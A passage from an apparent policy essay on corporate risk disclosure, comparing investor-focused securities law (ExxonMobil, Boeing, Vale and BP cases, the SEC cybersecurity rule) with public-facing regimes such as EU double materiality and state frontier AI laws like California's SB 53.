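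The dispute was over two figures ExxonMobil used for the cost of carbon emissions. The company told investors that it used a "proxy cost" of carbon, an estimate of how much all future climate policies would add to the cost of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. It expected this to approach $60 in 2030 and $80 in 2040 in richer countries. ExxonMobil used the proxy cost to forecast demand for oil and gas. When planners evaluated a project, they separately estimated what it would have to pay for its own emissions, and that figure was usually lower. In Alberta, Canada, for example, some internal models used the existing local levy, which covered only part of a project's emissions. New York argued that ExxonMobil had led investors to expect the higher figure for both purposes.

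After a trial with 18 witnesses, Justice Barry Ostrager (2019) rejected the claim in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*. He found that the two costs served different purposes and that ExxonMobil's publications distinguished between them. He also saw no evidence that the two reports at the center of the case had moved the share price when they came out, or that analysts had noticed them. New York had therefore failed to show, under the *TSC* test, that any misstatement would have altered the total mix of information. The state lost even though its securities statute, the Martin Act, did not require it to prove intent or reliance.

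New York had sought between $476 million and $1.6 billion for a fund to repay shareholders, according to White & Case (2019). ExxonMobil paid nothing. The state did not appeal, the company's lawyers told another court in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey* (Paul, Weiss, 2020). Even if the state had won, people whose homes flood more often as the climate warms would have received nothing.

Ostrager wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case." He did not absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility, and the company did not dispute that its operations produce greenhouse gases or that these gases contribute to climate change.

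The risk factors he quotes from ExxonMobil's annual reports show the same division. The company warned that, "due to concern over the risk of climate change", countries were adopting rules that could raise its costs and reduce demand for its products. It used the same paragraph, word for word, in its reports for 2015 and 2016. Alphabet's warning about AI safety laws follows the same pattern.

### Late action, and money for investors

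| Company | Harm to others | When the authorities brought the case | What the company paid | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vale | 270 deaths | 3 years and 3 months after the collapse | $55.9 million | Not stated in the SEC's announcements |
| Boeing | 346 deaths | 3 years and 6 months after the second crash | $200 million | Investors |
| BP | 11 deaths and a vast oil spill | 2 years and 7 months after the explosion | $525 million | Investors, under the SEC's plan |
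| ExxonMobil | A contribution to climate change | While the harm was still building | Nothing | Nobody |

The SEC could not have acted before the first deaths at Boeing or BP, because both companies made their false statements afterward. It had about three years with Vale, but it had no way of seeing the audits. Private investors also usually have to wait until bad news has lowered the share price. An AI developer could release several generations of models in the time it took to bring any of the three cases that ended in payment.

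New York sued ExxonMobil without waiting for a sudden disaster, and lost. Without a disaster, it is harder to show that a particular statement mattered to investors, and there is no dated event to compare it with. Still, one judgment under one state's law does not prove that cases brought before a disaster must fail.

The ExxonMobil case also shows that a company can endanger many people without misleading investors. If an AI developer's prospectus accurately disclosed that its model could help terrorists make a virus, and that it would sell access anyway, investors could decide whether the profits justified the legal risk. That disclosure would fulfill the purpose of securities law, but it would not make the virus any less likely.

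Consumer fraud law can protect a company's customers even if they own no shares. Massachusetts also sued ExxonMobil in 2019, combining investor claims with claims that the company had deceived consumers, according to E&E News' *N.Y. loses ’round one,’ but fight against Big Oil isn’t over*.

### "Everything is securities fraud"

Matt Levine uses the phrase "everything is securities fraud" to describe how American law turns disasters into investor lawsuits. In *Is Everything Securities Fraud?*, the law professor Emily Strauss (2022) quotes his explanation that when a company does something bad, one regulator can punish it for the act, and the securities regulator can punish it again for not telling shareholders. Levine finds this strange because companies generally do the bad things to make money for those shareholders.

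"Everything" is an exaggeration, especially since *Macquarie* limited lawsuits over what companies leave unsaid. But large companies talk about safety constantly, and after an accident lawyers can usually find an earlier statement that looks false.

Strauss counted these cases among securities class actions filed from 2010 to 2015, leaving out those against financial, service and utility companies. She read the latest complaint in each one and removed challenges to mergers, which left 399. For each case, she asked who had suffered most directly from the alleged misconduct. If a drug company exaggerated a new medicine's chances of approval, the main victims were its shareholders, because no patient could yet buy it, but if it ignored warnings about a medicine already on sale, the main victims were patients. Outsiders had suffered most in 66 of the 399 cases, or 16.5 percent.

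Judges were about 20 percent less likely to dismiss those 66 shareholder lawsuits than the others, and the average settlement was more than twice as large. The differences persisted when Strauss controlled for company size and several other factors.

Government investigations probably explain much of this success, because an inquiry by a safety or environmental agency can supply the details that investors need for their complaint. Investors therefore usually sue after regulators have started looking into the harm. This is discouraging for AI, because few agencies have comparable powers to inspect a developer's records, and investors will find it harder to sue over an accident that no public body has investigated.

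The US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute calls the legitimacy of such suits "suspect" and accuses lawyers of filing first and investigating later. The high settlements seem to contradict this, but Strauss does not consider them conclusive. Companies may pay to get an embarrassing accident out of the news, and pension funds may choose these cases because the defendants are rich and the damaging facts are already public. A safety agency's finding that a car was dangerous is also weaker evidence of investor fraud than an SEC investigation would be.

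### What the lawsuits may prevent

Some lawyers who represent investors argue that these cases deter companies from hiding dangers. The argument is hard to test because nobody can count the lies that executives decided not to tell. Strauss offers one piece of indirect support. In about a fifth of the cases where outsiders had suffered most, shareholders recovered money but neither the victims nor any regulator did. The investors' suit was the only one that cost the company anything in those cases, though some of the payments may have been small sums to settle weak claims.

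The threat is probably strongest against specific reassurances that people inside the company know to be doubtful, like Boeing's. Someone has to write such a statement and someone has to approve it, and a lawyer can ask either of them for the evidence. The threat is weaker against carelessness. BP had already recorded a charge of $38.1 billion for the accident when it settled, according to BP (2012), so the SEC's penalty added less than 1.5 percent. If the risk of losing the larger sum did not make BP careful enough, the risk of the added penalty would hardly have done so. But the penalty could make it more expensive to lie once the oil was flowing.

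If the SEC's allegations are true, an investor lawsuit over one dam did not deter Vale from being dishonest about another. In November 2015 a dam collapsed at a mine Vale owned jointly with BHP, killing 19 people, and investors sued Vale in New York the next month. The SEC dates the manipulation of the Brumadinho audits from 2016, while that suit was pending. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Charges Vale with Securities Law Violations after Brumadinho Dam Collapse* (2022) says the agency alleged that Vale had acted "knowingly or recklessly".

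Investor cases can also help the public by producing evidence. ExxonMobil had to hand over millions of pages, and New York made scores of its internal models and memoranda public at trial. Journalists and other governments can use those documents even though the state lost. In its complaint against BP, the SEC compared the wording of three dated filings with the estimates the company held on each date. It could do this because the filings recorded what BP had said, when and to whom. An AI developer's prospectus creates a similar record, which a reporter or a safety agency can compare with test results that emerge later.

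Securities law can also reach across borders. The SEC could sue Vale over what it told American lenders about a dam in Brazil, even though no US agency could inspect the dam. A frontier model can harm people in countries that have no power over its developer, and an American investor case may produce some of the evidence those people need. This reach is useful, but the SEC sued Vale more than three years after the Brumadinho dam collapsed, too late to protect the people there.

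### Shareholders paying shareholders

*Event-Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* sets out the theory behind these suits. A false statement inflates the share price, and people who buy at the inflated price lose money if they still hold the shares when the inflation disappears. The company then compensates them. The usual objection is that the company belongs to its shareholders, so the compensation also comes from shareholders.

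Suppose a company has 1 billion shares, and a lie about safety inflates the price by $10. Investors buy 200 million shares before the truth comes out and lose $2 billion. The company settles for $400 million, and the lawyers take $100 million of that.

| Investor | Effect of the lie, per share | Effect of the settlement, per share |
|---|---|---|
| Bought during the deception and still holds | Loses $10 | Receives $1.50 but bears $0.40 of the cost |
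| Bought before the deception and still holds | None | Bears $0.40 |
| Sold during the deception | Gains $10 | None |

The people who sold at the inflated price keep their gains, though they may have known nothing of the lie. A large index fund is likely to be in all three rows at once. Over many such cases its gains and losses roughly cancel out, leaving it with its share of the legal fees. Insurance covers many settlements, but companies pay the premiums. The president of the insurer Chubb, quoted by Strauss, said in 2019 that lawyers on both sides had received half of the nearly $23 billion that securities claims had cost over five years. An insurer has an obvious interest in complaining about this, but the size of the legal bill is a fair point against treating the suits as compensation.

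When the SEC puts a company's penalty into a fund for investors, the company's current shareholders again bear the expense. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 at its shareholders' expense, and the fund distributed it to people who had bought shares from late November 2018 onward. Someone who had held Boeing shares since 2010 bore part of the penalty but could claim nothing for those shares. Only Muilenburg's $1 million, about half of one percent of the total, came from a person who had made the statements.

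Circular payments can still deter if executives dislike being sued, lose their jobs over it or fear a personal penalty. But they may have the opposite effect on shareholders. Strauss notes that investors may prefer a company to cut corners on safety as long as it is unlikely to be caught. Their shares are worth more if it isn't caught, and a settlement returns part of their loss if it is. Shareholders who expect that protection have less reason to question the company about safety before an accident.

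The cases also give companies a reason to say less. New York relied mainly on two reports that ExxonMobil published in 2014 after shareholders asked for them and agreed to withdraw two proposals in return. The state did not claim that the company's annual reports were misleading. If ExxonMobil had refused the shareholders' request, the state would have had much less to challenge.

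## Should disclosure serve investors or everyone at risk

Regulators, investors and scholars disagree about whether companies that must warn investors about a danger should also have to warn the people exposed to it, and about which law should require that. Securities law entitled the lenders who bought Vale's bonds to a warning. These lenders chose to lend, earned interest for bearing the risk, and could sell the bonds whenever they found a buyer. The people who lived below Vale's dam at Brumadinho had not agreed to the danger, were paid nothing for bearing it, and could not transfer it to anyone else.

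### Consent, pay and exit

Investors can buy the upside of AI, but "Nobody can buy out of the downside", as Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) says of the company's share sale. Chakravorti makes the same point about people AI has already harmed, who he says bore that harm "mostly without consent or return".

The contrast between investors and bystanders is less sharp in practice. Millions of people own shares through pension plans and index funds, so they may own part of an AI developer without having chosen it or read its prospectus. Many bystanders also gain from AI, for instance through better medicines or cheaper services. But people's gains are not proportional to the danger they face. A farmer who has never used a chatbot could die in an engineered pandemic as easily as a paying subscriber, who could not escape that danger by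 canceling.

What disclosure can achieve depends mainly on consent. An investor who reads about a risk and buys anyway has accepted it, so the law can require nothing more of the company, but residents don't accept the risk of a dam bursting by reading about it. A company is therefore not entitled to endanger bystanders just because it has warned them, however candidly. The value of the warning to them depends on what they can do with it.

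### What a warning is for when the reader cannot leave

People who cannot escape a danger on their own may still be able to reduce it together. They can vote, press for regulation, protest or prepare for the harm, and they need somewhat different information for each.

| Use of the warning | What people need to know |
|---|---|
| Voting | How dangerous the company's leaders think their models are, and which laws they have lobbied for or against |
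| Regulation | Test results, incidents and failed safeguards, in a form that allows comparison between companies |
| Protest and boycott | Which company made a decision, and whether its own experts objected |
| Preparation | What kind of harm could come, how soon, and what would reduce it |

Politicians have already used Anthropic's sentence about risks to humanity. According to Direct Message News, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the company after it filed and called for a closer look at the dangers before ordinary investors' money was tied up in them. In November she quoted the warning and urged Congress to put safeguards on AI development. But much of her complaint was about Americans' retirement savings, so she was speaking partly for investors. In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned but before the prospectus was public, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence.

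One alarming sentence in a disclosure can start a political argument, and campaigners who quote it as a confession tend to leave out its conditions. But it does not give a legislator enough detail to write a testing requirement, or a hospital enough to decide what to stock.

Political remedies also leave out most of the people at risk. About 96 percent of humanity lives outside the United States and has no vote on how it regulates its AI developers. Foreign governments can restrict the sale of a model, but they have no power to inspect an American laboratory. Many of these people may be able to do no more than prepare, and preparing requires the most detailed disclosure.

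Some of this information could be useful without being published. A health agency told in confidence about a dangerous test result could prepare hospitals without alerting anyone who might want to repeat the test. But voters and protesters cannot use a confidential report or tell whether the agency acted on it.

### Keeping disclosure to investors' returns

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins wants companies to report to investors about their investments and nothing else. In his July 2026 speech, he says that information counts as material only if it helps people evaluate financial returns. He thinks others have "hijacked" the word with phrases such as "double materiality", a standard that requires companies to report both the risks they face and their effects on people and the environment. He says such standards have no basis in the case law.

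The best argument for this view is that investors share an interest in returns but otherwise want incompatible things. One fund may refuse to finance frontier AI on moral grounds, while another may believe that slowing AI would lead to more deaths. Commissioner Hester Peirce, whom Atkins cites, accepts that people may reasonably consider other things when they invest, but says that considering returns is what makes them investors. If companies had to report whatever any shareholder cared about, it is hard to see what would limit their reports.

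A financial standard also gives readers a common unit. Investors can compare risks as different as a flood, a lawsuit and a failed product by how much each would cost the company.

The SEC's lawyers, accountants and economists can judge whether a company has overstated its revenue, but they have no special ability to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus. Peirce voted against the agency's cybersecurity rule in 2023 and has called it a "compliance checklist" that the SEC "is not qualified to write", according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*.

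In 2010 Congress tried to use the SEC to reduce violence in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It ordered the agency to make companies report whether their products contained minerals that might finance armed groups there. Many companies reported that they could not determine where their minerals came from, and a federal appeals court held that making companies say their products had not been found to be "conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. The experience supports Atkins's point about competence, but it also shows that Congress can give the SEC a task outside finance.

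Atkins's case is weaker on comparability. He wants fewer specific requirements and more reliance on each company's judgment. SpaceX and Anthropic each judged which AI dangers were material, and a reader cannot tell from their disclosures whether one company's models are more dangerous or its lawyers were more forthcoming. A rule that made every developer report the same tests would allow a better comparison, but it would be the kind of detailed requirement he hopes to remove.

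Atkins also expects market forces to bring out other information that investors want, such as the extra performance measures that companies volunteer. This works for facts that help investors make money, but not for the death toll of a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway, because the number of deaths wouldn't change how much investors lose.

He says the number of public companies has fallen by 40 percent over the past few decades, and he wants lighter rules to make going public more attractive. But if disclosure duties do keep companies private, a rule that required only listed developers to report catastrophic risks would reward developers for staying private. His concern is therefore a reason to impose the duty on dangerous companies whether or not they are listed.

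### The cybersecurity rule as a model

Strauss and colleagues accept that disclosure should depend on what matters to investors, but they think companies already owe investors much more information about AI than they provide. They want prosecution of false claims to continue, and they also propose four changes.

| Proposal | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| SEC guidance | Examples of AI events that companies should consider reporting, including significant changes to safety guardrails |
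| A new item on Form 8-K | A prompt report when an AI failure or change has a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance or financial results |
| A new section of Form 10-K | A yearly account of how a company tests and monitors its AI, who is accountable, and which outside suppliers it depends on |
| Duties for large private companies | Registration with the SEC after, for example, $1 billion in private fundraising or 250 shareholders |

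The last proposal would have affected frontier developers most. Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both private. They blame a 2012 law that raised the limit on how many shareholders a company could have before it had to register, from 500 to 2,000. A fund that pools money from many investors counts as one shareholder, but they would count its investors individually. Anthropic's total announced funding passed $1 billion in 2023, so under the suggested limit it would probably have had to register about three years before it published a prospectus.

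The proposals would also use an existing system of forms, reviewers and penalties. Strauss and colleagues expect auditors, insurers and researchers to build on the reported facts, and investors to offer cheaper capital to companies that manage AI well. They also propose that companies attach machine-readable labels to the main facts so that anyone can compare them.

Their model is the rule in which the SEC (2023) required companies to report material cybersecurity incidents and to describe each year how they manage the risk. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, reasoned that the loss of "millions of files" may matter to investors as a factory fire would. Companies have four business days, the usual deadline for a current report, from when they decide that an incident is material. They can delay if the US Attorney General agrees that disclosure would seriously threaten national security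 or public safety, according to Coverager's *US SEC adopts new cyber rules*.

An AI version would need a similar exception. If testers found a way around the filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, publishing the method before the developer could fix it would be reckless. The cybersecurity rule already allows for this by not requiring companies to describe the weakness or how the attackers got in.

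Strauss and colleagues say the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule seems to have worked. They find that companies report incidents faster and in more comparable form, and appear to spend more on cybersecurity. But Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) finds far fewer reports in the first year than people had expected given the growing threat, and says that companies gave little more than "the bare minimum" of detail. In the two years after the SEC clarified the rule's scope in 2024, only 29 companies filed under the mandatory item, according to a law firm's count cited by American Banker. Another 50 announced incidents through the voluntary route, which SEC staff had recommended for incidents that a company had not judged material. These voluntary reports suggest that the rule, or the expectations around it, led companies to disclose more than they had to.

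Disclosure disciplines a company through its share price only if the price responds. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 incident reports by 36 companies. From the day before the report to five trading days after it, their shares fell by an average of 3.07 percent. The average fall was 7.49 percent among companies worth less than $2 billion, while the shares of larger companies rose by 0.43 percent. These figures are rough, because Block did not subtract the movement of the wider market and some companies filed two or three reports. But the gap is large, and it makes sense, since a hack that cripples a small company may only inconvenience a large one. Investors might react just as calmly if a developer worth more than $1 trillion reported an AI incident, unless they expected the incident to lead to regulation.

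Banks want the SEC to repeal its cybersecurity disclosure rule. The community bankers' association ICBA (2026) and other groups object that the rule singles out cybersecurity above every other risk, and they could make the same objection to a disclosure item for AI. They also argue that the reports help attackers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that supports mandatory reporting, replies in American Banker that a filing without technical detail hardly gives attackers a roadmap. The bankers answer that even a bare announcement identifies a weakened target, and that automated attackers could search the SEC's database for such companies. Extortionists have also used the rule, as when one ransomware gang reported its own victim to the SEC to pressure it into paying.

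The banks would still report attacks to their regulators in confidence. Mark Dalton of R Street grants that sharing technical details with defenders differs in principle from telling the public that an attack happened, but he regards the two as complementary. That seems right for AI as well. An agency could receive the prompts that defeated a safeguard, while the public learned that someone had defeated it and whether the developer had fixed it. Regulators also already examine banks, which gives banks a stronger case for relying on confidential reports than frontier developers have.

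Even a successful AI disclosure item would leave out dangerous capabilities that had not yet affected the business. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies track indicators such as how often users get past a model's safeguards, and consult lawyers when the numbers change sharply. This would catch some dangers early.

Critics at the SEC think even the existing cybersecurity disclosure rule goes too far. Peirce objected that the agency "rejects financial materiality as the touchstone for its disclosures", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements for Public Issuers*. However, the duty to report incidents does depend on materiality to investors. A proposal to report dangerous capabilities would depart much further from that standard, and her dissent suggests it would fare poorly under the SEC's current leadership.

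### Shareholders who own the whole market

Some investors may have financial reasons to care about harm to outsiders. A fund that owns shares in nearly every listed company will lose money on its other holdings if one company's accident damages the economy. The law professor Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that this gives the largest fund managers a reason to press individual oil companies to reduce emissions, even if doing so lowers those companies' profits somewhat.

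The arithmetic can favor safety. In the earlier example, a $20 billion precaution would save a developer's shareholders $15 billion in expected losses and outsiders $85 billion, so people who owned only that developer would reject it. Now suppose a fund owns the same percentage of every listed company, and let f be the fraction of the outsiders' loss that falls on those other companies. In billions of dollars, the precaution saves listed companies as a whole 15 + 85f, so the fund should support it if:

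15 + 85f > 20

This is true when f is more than about 6 percent. A disaster that did $10 trillion of damage could easily exceed that, since it would close factories, empty shops and disrupt trade.

This argument is attractive because it almost meets Atkins's definition of materiality. The information would help investors evaluate financial returns, though on their whole portfolio rather than on the one share they were buying. Courts have usually considered the value of the company that issued the security, so a developer could not be sure whether portfolio losses made a fact material.

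A portfolio is still a poor measure of human harm. A disaster that killed a million people in a country with few listed companies might barely affect a global index fund. The fund could even profit from some harms, for example if AI reduced wages and companies kept part of the savings. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares held by households, so even a market of perfectly diversified investors would mainly represent that group's interests.

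Fund managers also have limited power over the companies that matter here. The founders of SpaceX and Anthropic have special voting rights. At other companies, shareholders can use SEC Rule 14a-8 to put a proposal to a vote at the company's expense, and ExxonMobil's two climate reports of 2014 came from such proposals. In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule. That would leave shareholder proposals to state law, and no state requires companies to publish them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

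Atkins says annual meetings should not host political debates with little bearing on returns, and he has some evidence that a few people dominate the process. One person was the sole or lead sponsor of about 41 percent of the proposals voted on in the year to June 2026, and only 8 percent of that person's proposals won a majority. But this is a weak case against proposals about catastrophe, because an index fund could reasonably say that such proposals concern its returns. Without the rule, the investors with the best financial reason to ask about harm to everyone would lose their cheapest way to ask.

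### A separate report for the public

Ann Lipton, another law professor, thinks the public shouldn't have to rely on investor disclosure for information about large companies. In *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), she observes that workers, communities, journalists and regulators have long learned about these companies from securities filings, even though the filings are written for investors. They lose that source when a company stays private. The filings also cover only what matters to investors, so people who want more have to argue, sometimes implausibly, that investors need it. Lipton would instead have lawmakers openly require disclosure for people other than investors, and cover large companies whether or not their shares trade publicly.

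Disclosure to everyone at risk solves two of the problems with the investor model. A developer could not avoid disclosure by raising money privately, and nobody would have to show that a danger to the public would also reduce the share price. It also has an American precedent. In 1903, three decades before the first federal securities law, Congress created a Bureau of Corporations to investigate large businesses and inform the public about them.

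A company's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is, though. A developer with a few hundred employees might train a very capable model, while a supermarket chain with a hundred thousand poses no comparable threat. A public duty for AI would work better if it depended on what a company's models can do or how much computing power it uses to train them.

In October 2026, four days after Anthropic's prospectus became public, Chakravorti called on the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", telling everyone other than investors what could go wrong for them. He compares it to the prospectus itself, which he says developed as a correction to the railway manias, when investors needed to know the risks they faced.

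He would work out its contents by comparing the prospectus with his register of AI risks, which ranks harms by severity and records who suffered them and whether remedies are ready. He thinks the prospectus leaves out people such as someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material.

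For AI used at work, the statement would state who checks the system's decisions and whether they have enough time, records and authority to overrule it. It would also report which safeguards have worked, whereas the prospectus acknowledges only that human oversight can fail when companies try to raise productivity. Chakravorti argues that investors need this information too, because customers' apparent savings may shrink once they pay for proper checking. If customers' gains depend on poor oversight, Anthropic's revenue may too.

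These facts would be useful, and a company could collect many of them without revealing secrets. But Chakravorti's register draws on investigations, court proceedings, press accounts and technical reports, and he says it covers people AI has already harmed. A statement based on it would address discrimination and overreliance well, but it would need another source, such as the developer's own tests, for a catastrophe that has never happened.

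Chakravorti bases his request for a Public Risk Statement on Anthropic's status as a Delaware public benefit corporation. State law requires such companies to report at least every two years on how they have served the people their conduct materially affects. He says Anthropic's reports so far describe effort more than results. The law gives the people affected little help, because the reports are addressed to shareholders, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. Ordinary corporations such as Microsoft and Alphabet have no such duty. Without a new law, a Public Risk Statement would be voluntary, and a falsehood in it would carry a clear penalty mainly if it also misled investors or customers.

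### Double materiality in Europe

The European Union has tried to serve both audiences with a single report. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, requires companies to report on any topic that passes either of two tests. A topic has financial materiality if it could affect the company's finances, and impact materiality if the company has, or could have, a significant effect on people or the environment in that area.

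Impact materiality depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it would be to undo. For harm that has not happened yet, the company also considers its likelihood. This resembles the weighing of probability and magnitude in *Basic*, except that magnitude means harm to the victims. The $85 billion that drops out of the investor's calculation would count in full. For possible violations of human rights, the reporting standards put severity ahead of likelihood. On that approach, a developer could not leave out a small chance of mass death just because the chance was small.

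The standards cover subjects such as pollution, working conditions, affected communities and consumer safety, but they do not specifically cover AI catastrophe. A company must add its own disclosures about any important effect it has that the standards leave out. A conscientious developer would therefore have to report on catastrophic risk, but it would decide how. An outside auditor would check the report, though few auditors know how to test a claim about biological weapons.

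The law's reach has shrunk considerably since 2022. The original version would have required about 50,000 companies to report, starting with the largest listed companies in 2025. In April 2025 the EU postponed the duty by two years for most of the rest. Lawmakers agreed a further revision in December 2025 and completed it in early 2026. It limits the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue, which removed well over four-fifths of the companies originally covered. Lawmakers also dropped plans for industry-specific standards, which might have been the natural place for AI rules.

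| | 2022 directive | After the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Companies meeting two of three tests (250 employees, €50 million in revenue, €25 million in assets), plus many smaller listed ones | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in revenue |
| Foreign groups covered | More than €150 million in EU revenue, plus a sizable EU presence | More than €450 million in EU revenue, plus a larger EU presence |
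| Industry-specific standards | Planned | Dropped |
| Double materiality | Required | Still required |

EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, also proposed in December 2025 to cut the number of mandatory data points by 61 percent. The retreat was mainly about cost and how many companies should report, and lawmakers kept the principle that a company must account for its effects on others. The largest AI developers, including American ones, could still be covered because they can meet the revenue tests. However, foreign groups do not have to report until 2029, for the year 2028, and a developer may have replaced its models several times by then.

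### Where the positions part

These proposals are easier to tell apart through an example than through their general principles. Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it outperforms experts on problems that arise in making a dangerous virus. The company uses the model only for its own research. Nobody has misused it, and the business has not suffered.

| Approach | Would the developer have to disclose the result? | Does the duty depend on selling shares to the public? |
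|---|---|---|
| Atkins | Only if it bears on investors' returns, and mainly in a prospectus | Largely |
| Strauss and colleagues | Probably not as an incident, though the annual section would describe testing | Less than now, since large private companies would register |
| Materiality to diversified investors | Yes, if the danger threatened enough of their other holdings | Largely |
| Lipton | Yes, if lawmakers included such results in the public duty | No |
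| Chakravorti | Only if the company chose to include it | No, but it relies on the company's legal form |
| EU directive | Probably, if the company judged the possible harm severe enough, but only once a year | No |

Atkins and Lipton both think investor disclosure works badly when it has to serve other purposes. Atkins would remove those purposes from the SEC's rules, and Lipton would put them in a separate law. Atkins's argument about the SEC's competence doesn't rule out having a different agency, with biologists and computer scientists on its staff, collect the virus result. A person could consistently agree with Atkins about prospectuses and with Lipton about disclosure to the public. The state laws that now require reports from frontier developers roughly follow that division.

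Strauss and colleagues have a more basic disagreement with Lipton about when a danger becomes reportable. They distrust capability thresholds as arbitrary and prefer to base reporting on effects that courts and investors already know how to recognize. This is sensible for most AI failures, such as a system that misprices loans, because the first failure is survivable and a prompt report can help prevent the second. It works badly for a catastrophe, where the first effect on the business may come at the same time as the deaths. Anyone who thinks such catastrophes are a serious possibility should therefore want disclosure of dangerous capabilities, even though tests for them are imperfect and some reports will be false alarms.

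Relying on diversified investors works only if fund managers learn of the virus result, care about losses across their whole portfolio, and have enough votes to change what the developer does. At a company whose founders control the votes, fund managers won't have enough, even if they meet the other two conditions.

The strongest practical objection to a separate public report is that it would be hard to enforce. An investor misled by a false prospectus can show what they paid, when they paid it and how much they lost. Someone misled by a false public report about an unreleased model usually has no loss to claim until the model causes harm, which they may not survive. To keep such reports truthful, lawmakers would have to give an agency the power to check them and to impose penalties before anyone is hurt.

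## Disclosure laws written for the public

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts deaths, serious injuries and harm to property as damage, but expressly excludes the lost value of shares. If an accident with an AI model cut its developer's market value by $500 billion, investors might be able to sue over the loss, but it would not count as damage under SB 53. New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. All of these apply even to developers that have never sold shares to the public.

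### What is in force

As of December 5, 2026, California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that rewrote it. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Most of its duties also begin on January 1, 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one "core regulatory template".

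The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A code of practice sets out the details. The code is voluntary, and a company that does not sign it may show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

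### Who must disclose, and about what

The state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Computing power is a better guide to a model's danger than a stock exchange listing, but it may become less reliable as training grows more efficient, because developers can then build equally dangerous models that fall below the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

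The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that computing power. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, the experts who led the drafting say they had 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warn that hundreds of models may soon pass the threshold.

All three states define catastrophic risk in the same words, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, so $1 billion is less than 0.1% of that value. The state laws therefore cover disasters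 that its shareholders might barely notice. They leave out harms that build up over many small incidents, such as discrimination or the loss of skills.

| | Securities law | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Investors | The public, and a state agency in confidence | Same | Same | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
| Trigger for publishing | Share sales, fixed dates and listed events | Release of a model, or a change to the framework | Same | Same, plus the yearly audit | When publishing helps to assess or reduce risk |
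| Threshold of harm | Importance to a reasonable investor | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage; a single injury for some incidents | Same | Same | One death, serious harm or a serious cyber breach |
| Deadline after an incident | Usually four business days, for listed events | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Permitted redactions | Few | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Same | Commercial secrets, and details that would weaken safeguards |
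| False statements | Banned in connection with trading in securities | Banned on catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same | Same | Fines for misleading the Commission |
| Outside audit | Of the accounts | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | "As appropriate" |
| Maximum penalty | Under Section 11, roughly the sum raised | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
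| Who may sue | Investors and the government | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The Commission imposes fines |

In all three states, a developer that learns of an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### What the public can read

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Reporting at each release suits a fast-moving industry better than reporting once a year. But the developer chooses the tests and writes the summary, so readers may not be able to compare companies. Illinois will at least require the summaries in machine-readable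 form.

These reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others. If a company uses a model solely for its own research, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months, and the public does not see it. The office would probably learn of a result like the earlier one on making a virus, but everyone else might first read about it in a prospectus.

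Incident reports are also confidential. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary, without names, starting in 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Voters can therefore learn that incidents happened, but not which companies were responsible.

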